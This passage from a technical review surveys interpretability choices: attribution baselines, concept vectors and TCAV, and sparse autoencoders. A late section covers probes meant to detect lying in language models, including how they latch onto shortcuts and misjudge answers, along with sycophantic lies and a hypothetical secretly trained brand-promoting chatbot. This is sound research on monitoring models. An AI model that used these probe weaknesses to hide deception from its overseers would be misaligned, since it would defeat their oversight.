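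For exact copies, grouping the two columns avoids the problem, because the group gets 20 under either kind of replacement and either model. For features that overlap only partly, the analyst has to decide what the explanation is for. I'd use marginal replacement to find out what a model computes and conditional replacement to find out what can be inferred from its scores.

### How far real explanations move

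In an early comparison on tabular data, Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five datasets, including spam emails, credit card fraud and criminal records. The baselines were a constant, the average over training examples, a blurred copy of the input, the input plus Gaussian noise, uniform random values, and the example in the dataset furthest from the input. To judge each set of attribution scores, they replaced the top-scoring features with random noise and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. A steep fall suggests that the top-scoring features mattered.

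No baseline did best everywhere. Uniform random values and the furthest case often barely beat a random baseline, if at all, perhaps because both produce inputs unlike anything in the data. The other four were generally competitive. On the fraud data, all six did about equally well.

This shows that a baseline can be bad, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when an analyst switches between two reasonable ones. Climate science offers better evidence. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the average global temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With an all-zero baseline, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they were spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the scores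 explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline, there was only 0.3°C to explain, and the scores were small everywhere. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results with the same baseline, so in this case the baseline mattered much more than the method.

Some methods have a baseline that the user never sees. The simplest multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, which roughly compares the inputs with all zeros. What a zero represents depends on how the data was prepared. If someone subtracted each column's average from its values, as is common, a zero represents the average for that column.

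Higgs and colleagues studied such methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a toy model of chaotic weather made up of three equations from 1963. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead and applied seven explanation methods at 500 points. Because they knew the true equations, they could calculate what each type of explanation should look like if the network had learned the physics.

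The methods fell into three groups: plain slopes, methods with a built-in baseline, and methods with a baseline chosen by the user. With one exception, the sizes of the scores in each baseline group correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical answer for that group, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the answer for the other. When signs were included, slopes had almost no correlation with the scores from built-in baselines. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the groups also use different formulas. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the two methods with a chosen baseline, both used the system's average state.

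*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for networks that solve physical equations, recommends choosing the baseline case by case. In one of its problems, fluid seeping through a porous material, setting a cell to zero turns it into a solid wall. On two problems, switching from an all-zero baseline to each sample's own average made no meaningful difference to how faithful the explanations were. But each baseline had its own explainer and its own reference values to match, so this result shows only that the software can estimate both sets of values about equally well. It doesn't show how much the two sets differ.

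### How large a background sample

After an analyst chooses a comparison population, the size of the sample drawn from it also matters. The SHAP documentation suggests that 100 random training examples are enough. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested this on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 separate background samples at each of several sizes and explained the predictions for 13,476 admissions with each one.

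| Background sample | Variance of the scores for age | Agreement on exact order | Agreement on quarter of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.3 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The last two columns run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every pair of runs agreed. Even with 1,000 examples, the exact order kept changing, although features mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. The top and bottom of the ranking were steadier than the middle. These results come from one dataset and one small network, but random sampling would produce the same pattern anywhere. The pattern also fits the case of Alice, the loan applicant whose top three reasons changed between runs with 100 background examples each. Computing time grows in proportion to the sample, so Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a small run and then using as many examples as time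 allows.

Lee and colleagues argue that the choice of reference data matters little when it has the same distribution as the training data. They are right, and this follows almost directly from the averaging formula, because two large samples from one population have nearly the same average. The result helps an analyst who is unsure whether to draw the background from the training set or from a similar test set. It doesn't apply when a bank compares a refused applicant with approved applicants only, because that reference group differs from the training data by design.

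### Faithfulness tests have baselines too

Choosing the baseline that scores best on a test of faithfulness is problematic because the usual tests need a baseline of their own. The deletion test must fill in the pixels it removes. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and puts back the original pixels that the explanation ranks highest.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. They varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as black, the average colour, random noise or shuffled pieces of the image. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. A researcher who wanted a particular method to win could probably find a replacement that favoured it.

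They also prove that this happens with a model as simple as a weighted sum. If the test sets features to zero, the best possible explanations include integrated gradients and the product of input and slope. If it adds uniform noise instead, the best ones are based on the slope alone. For example, suppose a weighted sum has two features, one with weight 1 and value 10 and the other with weight 5 and value 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 10 and 5, so the first matters more. Changing each by 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 2.5, so the second matters more.

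The insertion test's rankings were fairly stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, which made it look much more reliable, but this stability is poor evidence that the test measures faithfulness. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's training data. A method can therefore score well simply by quickly making the images more like that data.

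In their comparison, replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most replacements, the classifier still confidently predicted a class when the image contained nothing else. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each model, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This improves the trade-off between removing information and avoiding strange images, but users still have to choose a baseline.

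Haug and colleagues' comparison of six baselines has the same problem, because they judged each baseline by replacing the top features with random noise. A different replacement might have changed the ranking. Their finding that no baseline is best in every case is more reliable than their ranking.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that two common inferences from attribution scores are unsafe. One is that if income has a large positive score, more income would help. The other is that if a feature scores zero, changing it would do nothing.

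The theorem covers methods whose scores are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The theorem also assumes that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes fairly simple functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the last condition.

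Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling. Someone looks only at the attribution scores and tries to tell which of the two describes the model. Whatever rule they use,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate when the second is. A coin flip has 1/2 for each, so it already reaches this limit.

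A model with income as its only feature illustrates the mechanism. It gives a score of 0 at the baseline income of 30 and a score of 1 at the applicant's income of 50, so completeness requires the attribution to income to be 1. But the score might still be rising at 50, in which case a small raise would help the applicant, or it might have peaked above 1 at an income of 45 and now be falling, in which case a small raise would hurt. The attribution is 1 either way because it depends only on the scores at 30 and 50, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether a raise would help. The proof extends this to models with many features by showing that any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

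This result concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so it might not matter for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the images.

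Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, which in the tabular data meant the average. Both baselines often performed near chance, though, and they stress that without strong knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance which baseline will suit a task.

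The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the right behaviour, or to slopes, which are reliable for small enough changes. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features can make feature-by-feature attribution fail even for extremely simple functions, though it gives a more hopeful result for scores assigned to groups. The theorem also doesn't address how well an attribution describes the comparison with the baseline, which is what the attribution measures.

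An auditor can still answer the forecasting question directly by changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, in a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is slow but often feasible, though the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together.

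### Matching the baseline to the question

Defenders of attribution can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that if each baseline corresponds to a different question, the scores should differ, and the analyst's job is to pick the right question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) makes this case with a rejected loan applicant and two features, A and B. The applicant's value for A looks like a point in their favour when compared with the whole training set, but it is the main reason for the rejection when compared with similar people who were accepted. Both statements can be true, since the applicant might have a better A than most people but a worse one than the most similar accepted applicants.

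The second comparison is probably the one the applicant wants. On three public datasets, Albini and colleagues found that, by a measure they designed, a background of 100 similar accepted cases gave the best guidance on how to reverse a decision. They also had to add an arrow for each feature, because a Shapley value alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower the feature.

This reply works for Mamalakis and colleagues' three temperature baselines, because each matches a question that a climate scientist might ask. It doesn't justify setting an applicant's baseline occupation code to zero just because zero is the software's default, since nobody wants to know how the applicant compares with such a person. The reply also fails if the reader isn't told which question the analyst chose. A customer who receives a list of reasons will naturally take them as the reasons for the decision, without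 realizing that a different baseline could have produced a different list.

A baseline that suits a customer's question can be wrong for an audit. Suppose a bank explains each refusal of a woman by comparing her with women it accepted. Gender has the same value on both sides, so its attribution is always zero, even if the model subtracts points for being a woman. The customer may reasonably ask why the bank refused her and not another woman, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs a baseline that differs in gender.

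Some researchers have tried to remove the need for the analyst to choose a baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average integrated gradients over many baselines from the data. Its own method uses a reference point where the model's output is as uncertain as possible. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but the analyst still has to choose the data. Maximum uncertainty is a sensible way to represent "no information" for a classifier, but the attribution then explains why the model gave this answer rather than being completely undecided, which is unlikely to be what a refused borrower wants to know.

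It seems better to start from the question and let it determine the baseline:

| Question | Suitable baseline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this applicant's score differ from the typical score? | A large random sample of all applicants | Small samples give unstable rankings |
| Why did the bank refuse this person and accept similar people? | Similar accepted applicants | The result depends on what counts as similar |
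| What changed since an earlier period? | Data from that period | An average state may never have occurred |
| Does the model itself use a given column? | Cases that differ in that column, with marginal replacement | The model may behave oddly on impossible combinations |
| Does the score reveal a protected trait? | Conditional replacement | Errors in estimating how features depend on each other |
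| What would happen if this feature changed? | None: change the feature and rerun the model | Many runs, especially for several features at once |

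## Choosing the example sets that define a concept

Attribution can score only the variables that a model receives, such as pixels or words, but many audit questions are about concepts that no single pixel or word captures. An auditor who wants to know whether stripes affect an image classifier, or whether a chatbot's activations change when it lies, has to look for the concept inside the network. That usually requires a concept set of inputs that show the concept (the positives) and inputs that don't (the negatives). The negatives act much like a baseline, because they determine what the concept is contrasted with.

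### From examples to a direction

To train a probe, the auditor picks a layer, runs every example through the network up to that layer, and records the activations $a$. Logistic regression then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{concept} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the positives and close to 0 for the negatives. The fitted formula is the probe. Moving the activations in the direction of $w$ raises the estimated probability fastest, and this direction is the concept vector.

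A simpler method takes the average activations of the positives and subtracts the average of the negatives:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula. On image networks, it was on average 46 times faster than the usual classifier, a support vector machine, and separated concept images from random ones about as well.

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with an AUC well below 0.5 usually ranks negative examples above positive ones.

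Since a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018 to check whether a concept affects the output. For each input $x$ from a class, such as photographs of zebras, the software computes the gradient of the class score, which describes how the score changes as each activation rises slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by the concept vector:

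$$S(x) = \nabla g(a_x) \cdot v$$

where $a_x$ is the list of activations for $x$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the class score. A positive $S$ means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which $S$ is positive. A score near 1 suggests that stripes push the network towards "zebra", and a score near 0 suggests that they push it away. The analyst repeats the calculation with vectors trained on random images, to check that the result differs from chance. TCAV counts only signs, so a concept that raises every image's score by a tiny amount still gets a perfect 1.

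### How the negatives can flip the answer

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with stripes and one that rises with grass. The positive examples for "striped" are photographs of striped animals on grass, and their activations average (1, 1). An auditor wants to know how stripes affect the score for "cow". The gradient of that score is (−1, 2), so stripes lower it and grass raises it.

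| Negatives | Their average | Concept vector | Effect on the cow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objects in a studio | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Plain animals on grass | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |

If the gradient is the same for every cow photograph, the TCAV score for "striped" is 1 with the first set of negatives and 0 with the second, even though the model, layer and positives are the same. The first vector describes the difference between striped animals on grass and objects in a studio, so "striped" is the wrong label for it. But the first probe could classify photographs like its training examples perfectly, and the auditor couldn't detect the wrong label from the score.

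In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence on "rather arbitrary" negative examples as a potential vulnerability that earlier work had largely overlooked. Someone who wanted a particular TCAV score could look for negative examples that produce it.

Real negatives can cause problems even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. They built vectors for clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, from 70 images per sign. With random images as negatives, the probes were right only 50–65% of the time. With negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite signs often resembled each other. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one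 for irregular blood vessels than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two vectors shared the same negatives. If so, each may have mainly separated skin with visible vessels from skin without them.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the clinical signs, even though many of the TCAV scores looked sensible. Those scores were consistent across layers, and irregular signs pushed the network towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

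### One classifier, two labelled datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic evidence that the choice of examples matters. They explained one classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using each of two image collections that already had object labels, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

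Their simplest method predicts the classifier's output from the labelled objects and reports the objects with the largest weights. For a hockey arena, ADE20k gave "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" among the top concepts, while Pascal gave only "plaything" and "road". For a cornfield, Pascal gave "dog" but ADE20k did not. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

A second method, NetDissect, labels single neurons according to the objects that activate them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons (the appendix counts 69) very different labels depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Some neurons respond to several things, so both labels could be correct, but only 7 of the 69 neurons in the appendix responded strongly to both labeled objects.

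For each of 32 objects, Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained one concept vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to a table, even though the vectors classified well, with mean AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

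Pascal and ADE20k show quite different scenes under the same names. Pascal's bedrooms tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's are whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the model's training data, and they offer a way to check the resemblance by retraining only the classifier's last layer on each dataset to imitate the original classifier's predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of the original's predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice but still far from ideal. They tested each method on a single model, so the size of the effect could differ for other models.

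A labelled dataset also limits which concepts an explanation can use, and some of them are poor choices because they are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognizes bedrooms partly by their beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how easily concepts and scenes could be learned, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for the labelled concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and all five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" scored lower, from toilets at 39.9% to screen doors at 9.6%.

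The comparison favours the scenes because the network was trained on them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing features. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept, but it is a good reason to doubt an explanation that relies on a concept such as screen doors.

### Contradictory vectors or many adequate ones

Vectors for the same concept can differ a great deal even when they come from almost the same examples, so a similarity below 0.1 is not necessarily a contradiction, even though two random directions could score as high. In a layer with 512 activations, such as the one Ramaswamy and colleagues used, random directions would usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero.

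Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the same 60 positive examples for each concept and redrew the 60 random negative examples 30 times. The support vector machines classified 81–93% of images correctly, but the vectors they produced had an average similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. Vectors based on averages were more similar to each other, at 0.60 to 0.83. Some of the difference comes from randomness in how the software trains the support vector machines.

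This variety arises mainly because these layers have far more activations than the auditor has examples. As a result, at least one direction, and usually many, will separate almost any two groups of examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable on their training images.

This explains less of Ramaswamy and colleagues' result, since they had thousands of images for 512 activations. Differences between the datasets probably explain more of it, although an object that appears in 1% of images still provides few positive examples. One could check by training vectors on two halves of ADE20k and by testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal's images. If the halves gave dissimilar vectors, or if the ADE20k vectors worked well on Pascal, the low similarity would be much less worrying.

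An auditor who only wants to detect a concept can use any adequate direction, but these directions can give opposite answers about how the concept affects the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, and striped images give (1, 1) while plain ones give (0, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect stripes equally well, although their similarity is zero. If the gradient is (−1, 2), the effect is −1 along the first direction and +2 along the second. The accuracy of the probes doesn't help the auditor choose between them, because it is the same for both.

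The neuron labels and the weighted lists of objects don't use concept vectors, so this defence doesn't apply to them. An explanation that gives "road" as a reason for "hockey arena" is worse than one that gives "ice rink".

### Why more examples may not steady a TCAV score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a narrower problem, in which the positive examples stay fixed and the negative examples are $N$ random draws from one population. They prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$. Experiments on image, tabular, text and combined image-text models showed the same pattern. The variance of the effect $S(x)$ on each input falls at the same rate, but in most of their settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew.

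The cow example shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditor draws negatives at random from a pool that is half studio objects and half plain animals on grass. If a share $p$ of the sample is on grass, the negatives average $(0, p)$, the concept vector is $(1, 1-p)$ and the effect on the cow score is

$$-1 + 2(1-p) = 1 - 2p$$

On average $p$ is 1/2 and the effect is zero. The effect typically differs from zero by about 0.1 with 100 negatives and 0.01 with 10,000, but it is equally likely to be positive or negative. TCAV uses only the sign, so the score jumps between 0 and 1 at any sample size.

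In a real class, the concept's effect is usually this close to zero for only some inputs, so the score jumps less between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau say a practitioner could see a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Scores do settle for concepts that have a clear effect on every input.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed supply of negative examples into several modest samples, training a vector on each and averaging the TCAV scores. An auditor who needs the vector itself, for instance to steer the model's behaviour, should instead train a single vector on all the negatives.

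Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split. Smaller samples give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5 and make real effects look weaker. They train one vector on all the examples and replace TCAV's yes-or-no count with a graded one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $\tau_i$ is the sampling error of $S(x_i)$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the count changes. An effect much larger than its error still counts as nearly 1 if it is positive or nearly 0 if it is negative, but an effect of zero counts as 1/2. One choice of $\kappa$ gives the same average as the split method with about a third less variance. If $\kappa$ is 1, each term is the probability that the true effect on that input is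 positive, assuming no prior information.

The graded count with $\kappa = 1$ doesn't fully solve the problem. Schnoor and colleagues' formulas imply that for an input with a true effect of exactly zero, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the auditor has. The result's variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a coin flip. Reporting the effect and its error would be more informative. In the cow example with 10,000 negatives, a reader could see from "0.00, give or take 0.01" that the concept is neutral for that pool of negatives.

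All of these methods deal with noise from sampling one population. In the cow example, averaging over many runs would give a steady 0.5 and hide that one kind of negative always gives 1 and the other always gives 0.

### Layers and entangled concepts

The auditor also has to choose a layer, and a concept vector from one layer doesn't have the same effect as one from another. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two such vectors could be equivalent only if the part of the network between the two layers had a very unusual form. They also tested this on generated images of simple shapes, where they controlled what defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes in every layer detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy.

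Contradictions this stark were uncommon. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement across layers from 0 (half the layers give a positive result and half a negative one) to 1 (all agree). The mean was 0.84 for the generated images and 0.87 for a standard image classifier. But 23% and 14% of the scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest. An auditor who tests a single layer could easily pick one that differs from most of the others. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

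Concepts can also become entangled, so that a vector for one partly represents another. In one version of the generated data, triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it was using colour. However, it could have used red as extra evidence and still classified every image correctly. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before trusting either. A vector can also depend on position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left".

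### Deception probes and the instruction pair

The most important use of probes in language models may be detecting lies. The examples are texts, and the instructions around a text can matter more than the text itself.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method for training deception probes. Each training example begins with an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers supply the model's reply, a simple statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Because the same statements appear under both instructions, the instruction is the only difference between positive and negative examples.

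Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUC each of these four factors explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on the range of options tested. The instruction pairs varied widely, from white lies to forgery, while the factual datasets all consisted of fairly simple facts. Including a dataset of insider-trading conversations, for example, might have made the choice of dataset look more important. For this kind of probe, though, the result is convincing evidence that a developer would gain more from changing the default instructions than from spending months collecting more facts.

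On ten test datasets, Gemma probes with the default instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which Natarajan and colleagues chose using separate samples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 (worse than guessing) to 0.697, was on a set of questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives otherwise.

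Natarajan and colleagues got the figure of 0.797 by running all the probes on each test dataset, then picking the best one and reporting its score on that same dataset. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and someone monitoring a deployed model won't have labels that show which probe is best.

Two checks tested how much of the gain was real. In the first, the probe that scored best out of 16 on half of a dataset was tested on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes aren't just luck. The second check used generated conversations for 16 known types of deception to test whether the probe designed for each type did well on it. The matching probe beat the default for 12 types but ranked in the top three for only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify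 the best probe.

Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in each dataset, although the probes may also exploit quirks of the dataset they were trained on.

### Intent or obedience

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, because the instruction matters much more than the facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many probes track whether the model is following instructions, or how likely the reply is.

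Researchers had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone who would get them wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that closely follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.862. But the true answers all came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones after the role's, so the probe could succeed by telling the instructions apart. When both kinds of answer came after the same role instructions, the AUC fell to 0.438.

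This drop alone doesn't refute the intent theory. If the role determines what the model intends, two answers given under the same role have the same intent, so a probe for intent should score about 0.5.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with it. The model gets a simple sum and a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The probe then compares a correct answer that breaks the rule with a wrong answer that follows it. The model isn't told to deceive anyone, but the same probe scored 0.170, which means it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. Similarly, in one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation.

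Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe with better examples. They started from an existing set of true and false statements and mainly added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer was the disobedient one. With both answers under the same role, the AUC rose from 0.885 for the closest earlier probe to 0.976, and on the formatting test it rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The role-play result is stronger evidence than the formatting result, because the training examples contained no such roles but were designed to remove the formatting shortcut.

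Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three tests for specific shortcuts almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on the role-play answers.

### Choosing positives, negatives and held-out sets

The auditor should start by writing down what the concept is supposed to contrast with. If the question is how the positives differ from typical inputs, random negatives are suitable. They are easy to collect, and a large sample reduces noise. If the question is whether stripes themselves affect the output, the negatives should match the positives in everything except stripes, including the animals, backgrounds and camera angles.

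Matching can also go wrong, as it seems to have done with the melanoma network. If the negatives for "irregular blood vessels" contain no visible vessels, the vector may represent vessels in general. Adding images of regular vessels to the negatives would probably help, because the probe could no longer tell the two sets apart by detecting vessels of any kind.

The positive examples should vary in everything except the concept. If every striped example is an animal on grass, the resulting vector may not work for striped shirts, even if the negative examples are chosen carefully. Both positive and negative examples should resemble the model's training data. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, based on tests with three image networks. More examples won't remove a bias they all share. If two properties nearly always occur together, the auditor should look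 for or construct cases that separate them, such as true answers that disobey an instruction.

Held-out examples from the same source as the training examples show whether a probe has memorized its training set, but not whether it relies on a shortcut that works throughout that source. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they almost always ranked false statements above true ones when the statements contained "not". This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Without negated statements in the test set, the early layers would have looked as good as the middle ones.

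A second held-out set should therefore contain cases in which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer. If a probe fails on this set, it may mean only that its training examples were too narrow. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that scored near-perfectly on the kind of example they were trained on failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so the model did have a direction that covered sycophantic lies as well as the other kinds.

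An auditor who tries several example sets and keeps the best one needs a third held-out set that isn't used to make the choice. Natarajan and colleagues' figure of 0.721 comes from this kind of procedure and is a fairer estimate of what a new user could expect than 0.797 is.

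## Choosing which internal features to interpret

A probe can detect only a concept that the auditor thought of in advance. If a developer has secretly trained a chatbot to promote a brand of dessert, an auditor who doesn't suspect this won't collect examples of dessert promotion to train a probe. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by producing a list of thousands of candidate features without labelled examples. The auditor still has to choose how to make the list and which few entries to read.

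### How a latent gets its direction and its label

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction and the directions can overlap. An SAE is meant to recover those directions from the activations alone.

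Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard method. The SAE takes a list of activations $x$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ holds one value per latent and $f$ typically turns negative values into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce

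$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of this push. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer with 2,304 activations. On average, 80 to 320 latents were active per token.

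This objective doesn't reward latents for having meanings that people would recognise, and it can favour misleading latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called absorption. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", and both have the value 1 on "short". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature incurs a penalty of 2 on that word. If the direction of the "short" latent also includes the "begins with S" direction, that latent can reconstruct the activations alone for a penalty of 1. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours this arrangement, and the "begins with S" latent doesn't activate on "short". Researchers found such a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. An auditor who read the texts that activated it most would see words beginning with S and no sign of the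 exception.

To label a latent, researchers run the model on a large collection of texts and find the passages that activate the latent most. A person or a language model then describes what the passages have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages for each latent and asked for a short description. They then gave a second instance of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to predict which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

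Before an auditor reads a label, someone has chosen the SAE's training data, dictionary size and initialization seed, and the corpus to search for examples. Someone also has to pick a few latents out of thousands.

### One neuron with three meanings

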